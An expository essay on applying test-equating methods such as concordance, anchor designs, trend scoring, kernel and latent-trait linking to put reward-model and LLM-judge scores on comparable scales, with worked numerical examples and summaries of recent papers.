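Language models can all answer the same prompts, so evaluators can often avoid vertical scaling by using one prompt set and one scorer. When each model size has its own reward model, as in the experiment by Haque and colleagues, evaluators must link the reward models' scales before comparing scores.

Comparisons between domains allow a concordance at most. The standard example is the table that matches scores on the SAT and the ACT, two American college admissions tests. In one version, mathematics made up 50% of the SAT total and 25% of the ACT total, and the table differed between men and women and among ethnic groups. Similarly, if correctness counts for more in one domain than in another, a link between them will depend on whether the generators used to compute it are strong on correctness or on style. Dorans has suggested a minimum correlation of 0.866 for a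 concordance, the level at which knowing one score halves the typical error in predicting the other. For reward scores, this would be the correlation between generators' scores in the two domains.

Code and stories may have too little in common even for that. Holland describes how the SAT matched its mathematics and verbal scales by giving both scores the same distribution among students tested in 1990. A student whose mathematics score was higher than their verbal score ranked higher in mathematics relative to those students, but the mathematics score still didn't measure verbal skill. Evaluators could likewise say that a generator ranks higher in code than in stories among a fixed set of generators, but not that its code is better than its stories.

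### What counts as a form

A set of prompts is the obvious counterpart to a test form, but a scorer can be treated as one too. Two reward models that score the same answers are like two forms that the same people take, and linking their scores is a fairly ordinary problem. The models may still fail several of the requirements for equating, since developers often train them on different preferences and one may be noisier than the other.

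A generator offset can show up as a failure of population invariance, but only if the two reward models being linked differ in that offset. For example, if one model scores generator A's answers 0.6 too high and the two models otherwise agree, the first model's scores need to be lowered by 0.6 for A and left unchanged for generator B. A link based on equal numbers of answers from each generator would subtract 0.3 from every score, which is too little for A and too much for B. If both models score A's answers 0.6 too high, the link is the same for A and B, so it passes the invariance check and A's scores remain 0.6 too high.

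Training can also make a link outdated. In Kentucky and North Carolina, scores rose somewhat more on the states' own tests than on the National Assessment of Educational Progress, which has no consequences for schools. The National Research Council explains that when teaching moves closer to a state test, that test in effect becomes easier, so an earlier link between the two tests is no longer accurate. Similarly, if a policy trained with reinforcement learning learns to score well on one reward model, its score from that model may rise faster than its score from another, and a link computed before training would no longer hold.

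Equating converts scores between forms of a test, but two generators scored by one reward model have taken the same form, so there is nothing to convert. The leniency of 0.6 corresponds to a test question that favours one group, or to a rater who marks one group's essays generously. Testers treat both as bias, and to detect it they need some way to tell which examinees are equally good.

### Why generators have no natural anchor

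Anchors, which are questions given to both groups, help testers tell whether a difference in scores comes from the test takers or the test forms. If one class averages 70 on form X and another averages 60 on form Y, the first class may be stronger or its form may be easier. If both classes also answer the same twenty questions and do equally well on them, the difference probably comes from the forms.

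Testers can also use anchors to compare raters. When different people mark essays in different years, testers have both groups mark the same set of essays and use the difference between their marks to adjust for severity. Moses recommends this method, known as trend scoring. It works because an essay stays the same whoever marks it, and it would work equally well for two reward models.

An anchor could measure leniency towards a generator only if the reward model could score the same answer once as A's and once as B's, with its quality unchanged. But a reward model normally receives only the prompt and the text. If A and B both reply "Paris", the two replies get the same score, however much the reward model favours A's usual style. Replies that differ in style are not the same material, and one may also be better than the other.

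Shared prompts don't solve this, because they cancel differences in difficulty but not in leniency. An analyst therefore needs other evidence that two answers are equally good, such as verified correctness. A program can check a mathematical result or test code without being influenced by style, and the analyst can then compare the scores of A's correct answers with those of B's. But correct answers still vary in quality, so if A also explains its steps better, it deserves some of its higher score. This method also works only in domains that have a checker, and the leniency there may not be typical. Zhu and colleagues, for example, found a much smaller mismatch in mathematics than on factual questions.

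Human grades also cover open-ended writing, but they are noisy, and matching answers on noisy grades biases the result. Suppose half of the variation in grades among each generator's answers is error. By Kelley's formula, which Holland describes as the oldest way to predict true scores, the best estimate of an answer's quality is then halfway between its grade and its generator's average. Since A's average quality is 0.4 higher, an answer from A is still 0.2 better than an answer from B with the same grade. The analyst would attribute that 0.2 to leniency and estimate leniency at 0.8 instead of 0.6. More graders per answer would reduce this error, but not any preference for A's style that the graders share.

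The analyst could also have a language model rewrite one of B's answers in A's style. If the content stays the same and the score rises by 0.6, the reward model is lenient towards that style by 0.6. But the rewriter may also correct a mistake, drop a caveat or make an explanation clearer. It may add features of its own style, or miss features of A's style that affect the score. Rewriting B's answers in B's own style would be a useful control, because any change in score would come from the rewriting itself. I would trust an estimate of leniency more if rewriting and one of the other methods gave similar figures, since their errors have different causes.

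### Fixing the question or adding points

Suppose a reading test contains a passage about sailing, and children from the coast do better on it than equally good readers from inland. Testing programmes usually revise or drop such a passage rather than add points to every inland child's score.

One reason is uniform scoring, the principle that children who give the same answers should get the same score. The law can also be a reason. In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting employment test scores by race or sex. Language models don't need these protections, but uniform scoring also has a practical benefit when evaluators score generators. If evaluators subtract 0.6 from all of generator A's scores, A's reply of "Paris" scores 0.6 less than the identical reply from generator B. That may be acceptable in an average over thousands of varied answers,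 where the correction is right overall, but it is an error when a developer uses the scores to choose between individual answers.

Adding points would also treat everyone in a group alike, although some inland children sail. The same objection applies to generators, because leniency can vary by topic and a short answer may contain little of a generator's usual style. Evaluators also have no offset for a generator they haven't studied, and it isn't clear which offset to use for an answer that one model drafted and another edited. A developer whose model had a large deduction could release it again under a new name.

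The remedy testers prefer, dropping or revising a question, is harder to apply to reward models. A reading test has many questions, so testers can drop one passage with little loss, but a reward model gives only one overall score. A judge that marks several criteria separately is more like a test, and evaluators could remove or rewrite a criterion that favours A. For a reward model, the closest equivalent to revising a question is retraining, as in CHARM. The retrained model still gives "Paris" the same score whichever generator wrote it.

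## Designs for collecting linking data

To link two sets of scores, an analyst needs the same examinees, the same questions, or two groups made similar by random selection. In testing, the plan for which examinees answer which questions is called a data collection design. With reward scores, the examinee can be a generator that answers two sets of prompts, or a single answer that two reward models score.

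### One group, both forms

In a single-group design, everyone takes both form X and form Y. If the group averages 70 on X and 65 on Y, then Y is five points harder for these people, because the same people took both. This assumes that taking one form doesn't affect performance on the other, which is false if people get tired or learn from the first form.

Linking an old reward model to a new one is the easiest case. The analyst scores one fixed set of answers with both models and compares the two scores for each answer. Scoring a text doesn't change a reward model, so there are no fatigue or practice effects. The main risk is a narrow set of answers. If they all come from one generator, the link may be wrong for other generators. The link can also be wrong if one model truncates long answers that the other scores in full.

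Linking two sets of prompts is harder because the examinees are generators, and an evaluator may have only a handful of them. Suppose five generators answer two sets of coding prompts and average 0.5 points lower on the second set, with individual drops between 0.2 and 0.8. Adding prompts would make the estimates of those five drops more precise, but the evaluator would need more generators to learn how much the drop varies across generators in general.

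Testers can balance out the effects of tiredness and practice by giving half the group test X first and the other half test Y first. Testing programmes often use this counterbalanced design in pilot studies with few examinees, according to *The Effect of Weighting in Kernel Equating Using Counter-Balanced Designs* (Qu, 2007). Evaluators can likewise show a judge two answers in both orders if it favours the one it reads first. Suppose the judge adds 0.3 to the mark of whichever answer comes first, and let $d$ be A's mark minus B's without that bonus. The difference is $d+0.3$ when A comes first and $d-0.3$ when B does, so the average is $d$. Counterbalancing works only if order affects both answers equally. If the bonus is 0.3 for A but 0.1 for B, the average is $d+0.1$.

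### Random groups

In a randomly equivalent groups design, testers split examinees at random and give each half a different form. They attribute any difference in average scores, beyond what chance would produce, to the forms. The ACT uses this design, and the SAT has used it since its 2016 redesign, as Moses notes.

An evaluator could shuffle 1,000 prompts and give 500 to generator A and the other 500 to generator B. The two sets are equally hard on average, but they can differ by chance. Suppose the variance of scores is 1 between prompts and 1 within them, roughly the even split that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found on HelpSteer. The standard error of the gap between A's and B's mean scores is then 0.09, compared with 0.06 if both generators answer the same 500 prompts. Both plans require 1,000 answers, so randomizing makes sense only when the generators can't share prompts, as in a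 live service that sends each user's request to one generator.

Random assignment also fails if the evaluator loses prompts afterwards. If A times out on hard prompts and the evaluator drops them, A's remaining prompts are easier than B's.

### Unequal groups with an anchor

When groups of different ability take different forms, testers can link the forms through an anchor test that both groups take. They call this design nonequivalent groups with an anchor test. The SAT first used anchors for equating in 1941.

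Suppose that last year an old generator averaged 3.0 on that year's prompts and 2.5 on 200 anchor prompts. This year a new generator averages 3.0 on fresh prompts and 2.1 on the same anchor prompts. Because the new generator scores 0.4 lower on the anchor prompts but still averages 3.0 on this year's prompts, this year's prompts seem to be 0.4 easier, and the new generator would have averaged about 2.6 on last year's.

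This calculation assumes that the anchor captures the whole difference in ability between the groups, as the *equate Package Vignette*, a guide to equating software, explains. If the anchor prompts had leaked into the new generator's training data and raised its anchor average to 2.4, the same calculation would give 2.9 instead of 2.6. An anchor of mostly mathematics prompts would also give misleading results if the main prompts were mostly writing. Even a good anchor corrects only for the difficulty of the prompts, not for any leniency. If the old generator is still available, running it on the new prompts is safer and turns the study into a single-group design.

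### Common persons

Testers call examinees who serve as anchors "common persons." Language models play this role in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*. The paper divides 5,600 questions from HellaSwag, a benchmark of common-sense questions, into 50 subsets and estimates question difficulty separately in each. It then rescales the subsets so that the average and spread of the same 3,467 models' abilities are equal across them. This is reasonable because all the subsets come from one benchmark, so a model's ability should be about the same in each.

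Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Optimal*, claim a common-person design for four different qualities: resistance to flattery, trustworthiness, empathy and creativity. Two judges assess every answer against yes-or-no criteria, with separate criteria for each quality. For each quality, a separate statistical model gives the log-odds that language model $m$'s answer to question $q$ meets criterion $r$ in the opinion of judge $j$:

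$$\log\frac{P}{1-P}=\theta_{mq}-\gamma_j-\delta_r-\phi_q.$$

Here $\theta$ is the quality of the answer, $\gamma$ is the judge's severity, $\delta$ is the difficulty of the criterion, and $\phi$ is the difficulty of the question. In each of the four fits, one per quality, the judges' severities must sum to zero, and so must the criterion difficulties and the question difficulties. Wang and colleagues argue that the four scales are comparable without further linking because the same models, questions and judges appear in every fit. They then average empathy and creativity into one score, called Peer, and the other two qualities into another, called Dignity.

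The shared material doesn't give the scales a common zero. Suppose a model meets half of the creativity criteria and so scores 0, but would meet only 12% of a stricter set. The criterion difficulties still have to sum to zero, so the fit can only account for the extra strictness by lowering the model's creativity score, $\theta$, to −2, although its answers haven't changed. Shared judges don't solve this, because both judges may be strict about creativity and generous about empathy. Their severities sum to zero within each quality, so strictness they share also lowers $\theta$.

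The scales also differ in spread. Across nine versions of one small model, empathy scores range from −3.7 to 6.2 and creativity scores from −0.8 to 4.0, so differences in empathy affect the Peer score about twice as much as differences in creativity.

Common-person linking would normally also rescale the scores so that the models have the same average and spread on every quality. Wang and colleagues skip this step, and the five larger models they compare average 8.7 on Peer and 7.4 on Dignity. Rescaling would make the averages match, but only by assuming that these models are as creative as they are empathetic. As with the SAT's mathematics and verbal scales, the scores would then show only where a model ranks on each quality within this group. Several pairs of the four qualities also have correlations of about −0.5, so the qualities clearly differ.

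The design is much better for comparing models on one quality. When Wang and colleagues added a third judge, which was much stricter on resistance to flattery, rankings within each quality barely changed (rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.98).

### Rescoring old essays

Testing programmes use trend scoring to check whether standards have changed since essays were first marked. Current raters re-mark a sample of the old essays, and a general fall in marks suggests that raters have become stricter.

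The choice of sample can make raters seem to have changed when they haven't. Programmes often take equal numbers of essays from each mark so that rare marks are represented. An essay with the top mark probably benefited from some luck, and a second rater would tend to mark it lower even in the same year. If top marks are rare, a sample with extra top-marked essays can make stable raters look stricter. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example in which the second mark is equally likely to be 1 or 2, whatever the first was. Depending on the mix of essays in the sample, the average mark seems to stay the same, move by 0.4, or move by 0.3 in the opposite direction.

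Simple measures of agreement have the same weakness. *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* (2022) shows this for the share of identical marks, and *Properties of Three Statistics Used to Monitor the Quality of Constructed-Response Scoring* (McClellan, Donoghue and Gladkova, 2023) shows it for kappa, which corrects agreement for chance.

A conditional test compares essays that got the same first mark. For essays that got a 4 from their first rater last year, it compares the second marks some of them got last year with the new marks the current raters gave some of them this year. It does the same for every other first mark and combines the results. In Donoghue and Sgammato's simulations, the usual paired test raised far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers of essays from each mark. The six versions of the conditional test averaged false-alarm rates of about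 2% or less and detected real changes 75% to 79% of the time.

If raters have drifted, testers can use the re-marked essays as an anchor to adjust the scores. *Comparisons Among Designs for Equating Constructed-Response Tests* (Kim, Walker and McHale, 2008) found that this has about as much equating error as using random groups. One new mark per essay may be nearly enough. Liao, in *Equating a Mixed-Format Test*, got similar results with one scorer and with two, although the converted scores tended to be too high for weak test takers and too low for strong ones.

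Drift among trained raters can be very small. In one large programme, its cumulative effect was less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points wide, as Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports.

### Rescoring after a reward model is retrained

A retrained reward model can shift much further, because preference training leaves the overall level of its scores undetermined. Donoghue and Sgammato note that their concerns also apply when a revised scoring engine replaces an old one. For a reward model, the procedure would be:

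1. Before retraining, save a fixed archive of prompts and answers from several generators, along with the old scores and the exact input format. Keep the archive out of the training data.
2. Score the whole archive with the new model, in the same format. This is cheap, and it avoids having to choose a sample.
3. Subtract the old score from the new one for each answer, and average the changes overall, by generator and by domain.
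4. If the change is about the same everywhere, subtract it from the new model's scores. If it varies, one constant will be wrong for some generators or domains.

Suppose the average change is +0.5 for A and +0.2 for B. Retraining has then raised A's scores by 0.3 relative to B's. The archive can't show whether the new model scores A too high or the old one scored it too low, so the analyst needs human grades to find out.

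The sampling problem arises again if an analyst looks only at the old answers that scored highest. Suppose the two models' scores have the same average and spread and a correlation of 0.8. The top 10% of answers by old score will average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean on the old model but only 1.40 on the new one, even though nothing has drifted. The conditional test doesn't transfer directly because it needs an independent second mark, and a reward model normally gives the same text the same score every time. A possible substitute is a second copy of the old reward model, trained on the same data from a different random start. This suggestion is based on an analogy with human raters, not on tests of reward models.

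### Anchors for language-model judges

Some benchmarks save money by having a judge compare every model with one fixed opponent, which their developers also call an anchor. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tested how much the choice of opponent matters. They had five judges compare all 231 pairs of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, or 866,250 comparisons in all. They then checked how closely the ranking produced with each model as the anchor matched the ranking from all pairs.

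Mid-ranked models made the best anchors. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation with the full ranking was 0.957 for the best anchor, Gemma 3 27B, and 0.818 for the worst, o3, which was also the strongest model. Llama 4 Maverick, one of the weakest models, did nearly as badly, at 0.827. o3 was a poor anchor because it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and when two models both lose to the anchor, the result gives little information about which of them is better. Pairs of models got different verdicts on 45% of prompts with o3 as the anchor, compared with 61% for the most informative anchor, o3-mini.

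The choice of anchor affects how many prompts a benchmark needs. To detect that one model does better than another on 55% of the prompts where their verdicts differ, an evaluator needs 617 such prompts. That means 1,012 prompts in total with o3-mini as the anchor and 1,372 with o3, both more than Arena-Hard contains. The choice of anchor changed the correlation with human rankings by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge, while changing the judge changed it by up to 0.18. A small pilot can identify poor anchors, because estimates of informativeness from only ten prompts correlated above 0.86 with the full results when at least three models were included.

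A mid-ranked anchor doesn't stay mid-ranked as models improve, so evaluators who want to compare results across years would have to replace it and run the old and new anchors side by side for at least one round. The anchor's rank also matters more for win rates than for raw reward scores. A reward model can give two answers different scores even if both are worse than the anchor's answer, so a strong anchor loses information only when an evaluator converts the scores to wins or quantiles.

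Answers of known quality can also serve as anchors, to test whether a scorer can recognize quality. Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026), in *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, took 500 questions from each of three benchmarks and had four small open judges mark one correct and one wrong answer to each. On a five-point scale, correct answers averaged 3.91 and wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59. When the judges could see the benchmark's correct answer, the averages were 4.90 and 1.60, a gap of 3.30. Stronger judges would probably do better without seeing the correct answer, but the usual statistical diagnostics don't detect when judges struggle to tell correct answers from wrong ones. The model fitted to these judges' marks still converged well.

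Guerra and colleagues used these anchors to define a quality scale, with correct answers at +1.5 and wrong ones at −1.5. They based it on marks from judges who could see the correct answer, but who marked the answers under study without it. This mismatch compresses the scale. If the conversion were linear, a correct answer marked without help would score 0.60 and a wrong one −0.85, so a true difference of 3.0 would shrink to 1.45. The scorer should receive anchors in the same form as the answers they help to scale. Guerra and colleagues also recommend holding out some items of known quality and distrusting any scale that separates them poorly, which is equally good advice for reward models.

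### A design for two generators and one reward model

The following design for comparing A and B combines the methods above, with sizes that are only illustrative.

| Part | Material | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Main set | 2,000 prompts, 500 from each of four domains, with one answer from each generator | Measure the reward gap |
| Human-graded share | Both answers to 400 of those prompts, 100 per domain, each marked by three people who don't know which generator wrote it | Measure the quality gap |
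| Anchors of known quality | 100 problems with an answer key, with one right and one wrong answer from each generator | Check that the reward model recognizes quality |
| Anchors from other generators | 100 prompts, each with answers from four other generators, from weak to strong | Link the reward model to later versions |

The evaluator should draw the 400 graded prompts at random within each domain, never by reward score, for the same reason that testers must take care when choosing essays to re-mark. The leniency estimate is the reward gap on these prompts minus the quality gap, with grades converted to the reward's unit. In the running example, it is 1.0 − 0.4 = 0.6. If the per-prompt estimates have a standard deviation of 2, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.4 to 0.8. Within one domain it would be twice as wide, from 0.2 to 1.0, so an evaluator who wants a separate correction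 for each domain should collect more than the 2,400 grades in this plan.

Before making any correction, the evaluator should use the anchors of known quality to check whether the leniency is constant. If right answers outscore wrong ones by two points for A but by only one for B, the leniency depends on how good the answer is, and no single constant will remove it. The evaluator should also compare the leniency estimates across domains and, at the end of grading, have the graders re-mark a random sample of the answers they graded first to see whether their standards have changed.

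Checking for leaked prompts requires a separate test with perhaps 200 newly written prompts. If generator A's lead is much smaller on these than on equally difficult older prompts, A may have trained on some of the older ones. Whenever developers retrain the reward model, the evaluator should rescore both anchor sets and the human-graded answers before comparing new scores with old ones.

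## Computing the link between two score scales

After collecting two sets of scores, an analyst needs a function that converts one into the other. Traditional functions match the average, the spread or the whole shape of the two distributions.

### Mean, linear and equipercentile equating

Suppose a reward model and a language-model judge score the same large set of answers. The rewards have a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.5, while the judge's marks out of 100 have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Mean equating pairs scores that are the same distance from their own averages. If $x$ is a reward and $\mu_X$ and $\mu_Y$ are the two means, the equivalent mark is

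$$y=x-\mu_X+\mu_Y.$$

A reward of 4.5 becomes 51.5. That is far too low, because 4.5 is well above the average reward and 51.5 is barely above the average mark. Mean equating makes sense only when both scales have the same unit, as when one reward model scores two sets of prompts. Linear equating also matches the standard deviations:

$$y=\mu_Y+\frac{\sigma_Y}{\sigma_X}(x-\mu_X).$$

The reward of 4.5 is one standard deviation above the mean, so it becomes 60. Reversing the formula turns 60 back into 4.5.

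Equipercentile equating matches each reward $x$ to the mark $y$ that has the same percentile rank. If $F(x)$ is the share of rewards at or below $x$, and $G(y)$ is the share of marks at or below $y$, then $y=G^{-1}(F(x))$. The table is based on the assumption that the rewards are normally distributed and that the marks have a long tail of low values (a reversed gamma distribution with a skewness of −1).

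| Reward | Answers at or below it | Mean equating | Linear equating | Equipercentile equating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 47 | 30 | 25 |
| 3 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 52 |
| 4.5 | 84% | 51.5 | 60 | 60 |
| 6 | 98% | 53 | 70 | 65 |

Linear and equipercentile equating differ most at the extremes. Kolen (1988), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Traditional Equating Methodology*, shows the same pattern for two forms of the ACT mathematics test. The two methods agree everywhere if the distributions have the same shape. A linear conversion can also give scores outside the scale, since any reward above 10.5 would convert to more than 100 marks. Equipercentile equating avoids this, but it has little data at the extremes. Out of 100 answers, only about two would score above 6.

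### Smoothing and kernel equating

In small samples, chance gaps and clusters in the scores make an equipercentile function bumpy, so analysts often smooth each distribution first. They usually do this by fitting a curve that keeps the mean, standard deviation and skewness of the data.

Judges' marks pose a further problem because they are usually whole numbers. If 30% of answers get less than 4 on a five-point scale and another 40% get exactly 4, then a mark of 4 covers every percentile from the 30th to the 70th. Kernel equating spreads each possible score into a small bell curve, which makes the distribution continuous. Vařejková, Martinková and Potužníková (2026), in *Sequential generalized kernel equating*, describe the whole procedure in five steps: smooth the data, estimate both distributions for one population, make them continuous, match percentiles, and evaluate the error. If a share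 $p_j$ of answers has the score $x_j$, and the bell curves are normal, the continuous distribution is

$$F_h(x)=\sum_j p_j\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{x-a x_j-(1-a)\mu}{a h}\right),\qquad a=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+h^2}}.$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and the bandwidth $h$ controls the width of the bell curves. The factor $a$ pulls each curve towards the mean, so that the spreading doesn't increase the overall standard deviation.

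With a small bandwidth, the result follows the data closely. With a large one, such as $h=100$ when $\sigma=10$, $a$ is about 0.1, so every curve is centred near the mean and has a standard deviation of 9.95. Their sum is almost exactly one normal curve with the original mean and standard deviation. Matching the percentiles of two normal curves is the same as linear equating, which is why Wallin and Wiberg describe linear equating as the limit of kernel equating as the bandwidth grows.

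Reward models give finely graded scores, so they need kernel equating less than judges do. Even for tests, the *equate Package Vignette* describes the differences between kernel equating and simple percentile ranks as mostly negligible.

### What matching assumes about the two groups

Both scorers in the example marked the same answers, so any difference between the distributions came from the scorers. Kolen describes what happens when the groups of examinees differ. If a testing programme converts its scores so that examinees average 50 every February and every August, but the August examinees are stronger, the same person would get a higher score by taking the test in February.

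Matching the distributions of two generators has the same flaw. Suppose again that a scorer gives generator A's answers their quality plus some leniency, $q+b$, and gives generator B's answers just $q$. The right correction subtracts $b$ from all of A's scores. Equipercentile equating does this only if, for every score $s$,

$$P(q_A+b\le s)=P(q_B\le s-b).$$

The left side equals $P(q_A\le s-b)$, so the condition holds only if A's and B's answers have the same distribution of quality. Mean equating requires only that they have the same average quality.

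In the running example, matching subtracts 1.0 from each of A's scores instead of 0.6. An answer from A with a quality of 2.8 scores 3.4, which converts to 2.4, the same score as an answer from B with a quality of 2.4.

### Linking through an anchor when the groups differ

An analyst can't always get two scorers to mark the same answers. Suppose a provider has withdrawn the reward model, and the developer kept the model's scores but not the answers. The judge has since marked a newer batch. A third scorer marked each batch at the time and can serve as an anchor. Its marks average 5 for the old batch and 6 for the new one, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. The rewards and the judge's marks have the same means and spreads as before, and each correlates at 0.8 with the anchor's marks.

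Linear equating without the anchor would still convert a reward of 4.5 to 60. But the new batch seems better, so the judge would probably have given the old batch an average below 50.

Chained equating converts the reward to the anchor's scale and then to the judge's. In the old batch, a reward of 4.5 is one standard deviation above average, which corresponds to 6 on the anchor. In the new batch, 6 on the anchor is average, which corresponds to 50 on the judge's scale.

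Poststratified equating instead estimates how the judge would have marked the old batch. It takes the distribution of marks at each anchor score $v$ in the new batch and weights it by how common that anchor score was in the old one:

$$P_{\text{old}}(y)=\sum_v P_{\text{new}}(y\mid v)\,P_{\text{old}}(v).$$

Each additional point on the anchor predicts 8 more marks from the judge (0.8 × 10), so the estimated average for the old batch is 42. A reward of 4.5 is one standard deviation above average, so it becomes 52. Analysts often do this calculation for a weighted mixture of both groups, which gives the same result here.

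Whether 50 or 52 is right depends on why the batches differ. If the three scorers measure the same quality equally reliably, and the new batch really is better, a gap of one standard deviation on the anchor corresponds to a gap of one standard deviation on the judge's scale, and the chained result of 50 is right. Poststratification would adjust too little, because noise in the anchor weakens its predictions. But if the developer created the new batch by choosing answers with high anchor scores, some of those scores were high partly by chance, and the poststratification result of 52 is right.

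The choice of method can reverse a conclusion. In an invented example from Kolen, one group averages 72 on form 1 and a second group averages 77 on form 2. The second group also gets 10 percentage points more of the shared questions right. If that gap is treated as a 10-point advantage on the whole form, form 2 is five points harder than form 1. But if the Tucker method, a linear version of poststratification, estimates the advantage at 4 points, form 2 is one point easier.

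When there is no anchor, analysts can match groups on background variables. Wallin and Wiberg do this with propensity scores. A person's propensity score here is the probability that they took one form rather than the other, given their age, gender and verbal test score. One of their methods equates scores within groups of people with similar propensity scores. The other also weights people by the inverse of their probability of taking the form they took.

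On the Swedish college admission test, both methods gave results close to those of an anchor. But the matching was imperfect, with only 30% of the twenty groups well balanced on age, 45% on gender and 75% on verbal score. The verbal score, the best of the three predictors, had a correlation of about 0.5 with the test score, while the anchor's was 0.81.

For reward scores, the background variables might be domain, language and prompt length. Matching assumes that among answers with the same background, quality is unrelated to which scorer marked them. This is plausible if a service sends answers to one of two scorers more or less at random. It fails if each scorer marked a different generator's answers, because two generators can differ in quality on identical prompts. Adding the generator as a background variable doesn't help, because each generator's answers all went to one scorer and so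 can't be matched with answers marked by the other.

A background variable may come from two different tests. In simulations, Vařejková and colleagues found that equating these two tests before computing the final link reduced bias in that link, particularly when the variable was closely related to the main score. However, matching the variable's distribution in the two groups would erase any real difference between them, which the variable is supposed to measure. Equating the background tests therefore requires comparable groups or a separate anchor.

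### Linking latent-trait scales

Latent-trait models, also known as item response theory, estimate a hidden ability for each examinee. A common version gives an examinee of ability $\theta$ the probability $\sigma(a(\theta-b))$ of answering a question correctly, where $b$ is the question's difficulty and $a$, its discrimination, is how sharply the probability rises with ability. The data don't determine the scale of $\theta$. For any positive $A$ and any $B$, replacing $\theta$ with $A\theta+B$, $b$ with $Ab+B$, and $a$ with $a/A$ leaves every prediction unchanged:

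$$\frac{a}{A}\big[(A\theta+B)-(Ab+B)\big]=a(\theta-b).$$

Software usually fixes the scale by setting the mean of the abilities to 0 and their standard deviation to 1 in each fit. If two groups differ in ability, their scales then differ by a slope $A$ and an intercept $B$.

The mean-sigma method estimates $A$ and $B$ from the difficulties of shared questions. Suppose three questions have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 in one fit and −1.5, 0.5 and 2.5 in the other. The second set is twice as spread out, so $A=2$, and the means of 0 and 0.5 give $B=0.5$. An ability of 1 in the first fit becomes $2(1)+0.5=2.5$ in the second. Models shared by both fits can serve as the link in place of shared questions, as in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*.

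One badly estimated difficulty can distort the mean-sigma result. Characteristic-curve methods are less sensitive to this because they compare each question's whole curve, which is the probability of a correct answer at every ability. They search for the $A$ and $B$ that bring the two fits' curves closest together. If $d_j(\theta)$ is the remaining difference for question $j$, the two standard criteria are

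$$\text{Haebara: }\sum_\theta\sum_j d_j(\theta)^2,\qquad \text{Stocking and Lord: }\sum_\theta\Big(\sum_j d_j(\theta)\Big)^2.$$

If one curve is 0.1 too high and another is 0.1 too low at some ability, they add 0.02 to Haebara's criterion but nothing to Stocking and Lord's, because the two errors cancel in the expected total score.

### Standard errors, and when to leave scores alone

The standard error of equating is the standard deviation that a converted score would have over repeated samples. For linear equating with normally distributed scores and a separate random sample of $n$ answers for each scorer, it is approximately

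$$\text{SE}(x)=\sigma_Y\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\Big(1+\frac{z^2}{2}\Big)},\qquad z=\frac{x-\mu_X}{\sigma_X}.$$

If each scorer marks a different set of 100 answers, the error in the example is 1.4 marks at the average reward, 1.7 at a reward of 4.5, and 2.4 at a reward of 6. If both scorers mark the same 100 answers and their scores have a correlation of 0.9, the error at a reward of 4.5 falls to 0.6.

These figures include random error but not systematic error, such as the error from an unsuitable anchor, which more data won't reduce. Kolen notes that the total error can be so large that it is better not to equate.

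The *equate Package Vignette* compares equating methods in a simulation with two forms of a 36-question test and samples of 100 examinees per form. Errors were measured against a link computed for the whole population. Leaving the scores unchanged gave a typical error of 0.71 points, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 for linear methods and 0.94 and 0.96 for equipercentile methods. When errors at common scores were given more weight, the linear methods did slightly better than no equating, but the equipercentile methods still did worse.

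Circle-arc equating gave the best results, 0.41 and 0.45. It estimates one middle point and draws an arc through that point and the two ends of the scale. The method could suit judges with a fixed range of marks, but reward scores have no fixed ends.

Leaving scores alone is an option only if the scales already roughly agree. For example, if one reward model scores two sets of prompts that differ in difficulty by 0.2, and the estimate of that difference has a standard error of 0.3, correcting by the estimate usually adds more error than it removes. But comparing a reward of 4.5 with a judge's mark out of 100 requires some conversion.

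Testers often ignore a difference between two equating functions if it is smaller than half a reported score point. Reward scores have no such unit, so evaluators would have to choose a threshold, perhaps half the smallest score gap that would change a decision.

Errors also build up along a chain of links. If a developer retrains a reward model nine times and links each version to the one before, with an independent standard error of 0.1 each time, the standard error of the link between the first and last versions is 0.3. Linking the latest version directly to the first, through a saved archive of scored answers, avoids this buildup.

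### Links already in use for language-model scores

Researchers have applied these functions to judges' marks and benchmark results. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest use of quantile mapping, another name for the equipercentile method. A judge works through a checklist for each text, a regression combines its decisions into one score, and quantile mapping converts that score to the human scale. The regression and the mapping both use 200 texts that also have human marks, so the two score distributions describe the same texts and the groups are comparable.

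With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, removing only the quantile mapping lowered agreement with human marks on all four datasets. Agreement here is quadratic weighted kappa, which corrects for chance and penalizes large disagreements more than small ones. The clearest drop was from 0.61 to 0.50, on short texts generated from structured data. But the mapping can't correct a poor ranking, because it keeps texts in the same order. When Hong and colleagues applied the regression and mapping to marks from a judge without the checklist, agreement on student essays rose from 0.46 to 0.54, compared with 0.71 for the full method.

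*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026), a looser match to this problem, studies whether language models act according to the personalities they report. A judge marks a model's decisions in short scenarios from 1 to 5, and quantile mapping converts the marks to the distribution of people's questionnaire scores. If 20% of the judge's marks are below 4 and 60% are at or below 4, a 4 becomes the average human score between the 20th and 60th percentiles.

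The judge's marks measure behaviour, while the questionnaire measures self-description. Among the 47 or 94 participants per trait, the two had correlations of only 0.21 to 0.54, so the converted marks are not interchangeable with questionnaire scores. The paper also doesn't specify whose responses make up the judge's distribution. If they are the participants' own, the groups are comparable, but if they come from language models, the mapping assumes the models have the same spread of personalities as the participants.

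*Rating the Raters* (2026) uses a latent-trait model to link human and language-model scales for rating comments. It shifts all the human difficulties by the constant that makes one item, sentiment, equally difficult on both scales. This requires people and language models to treat the sentiment item alike, but it doesn't require comparable groups of comments. Two other items, hate speech and dehumanization, swapped places in the order of difficulty between the scales, so not every item behaves the same way on both. Because sentiment is the only anchor, any such discrepancy in that item would shift the whole link.

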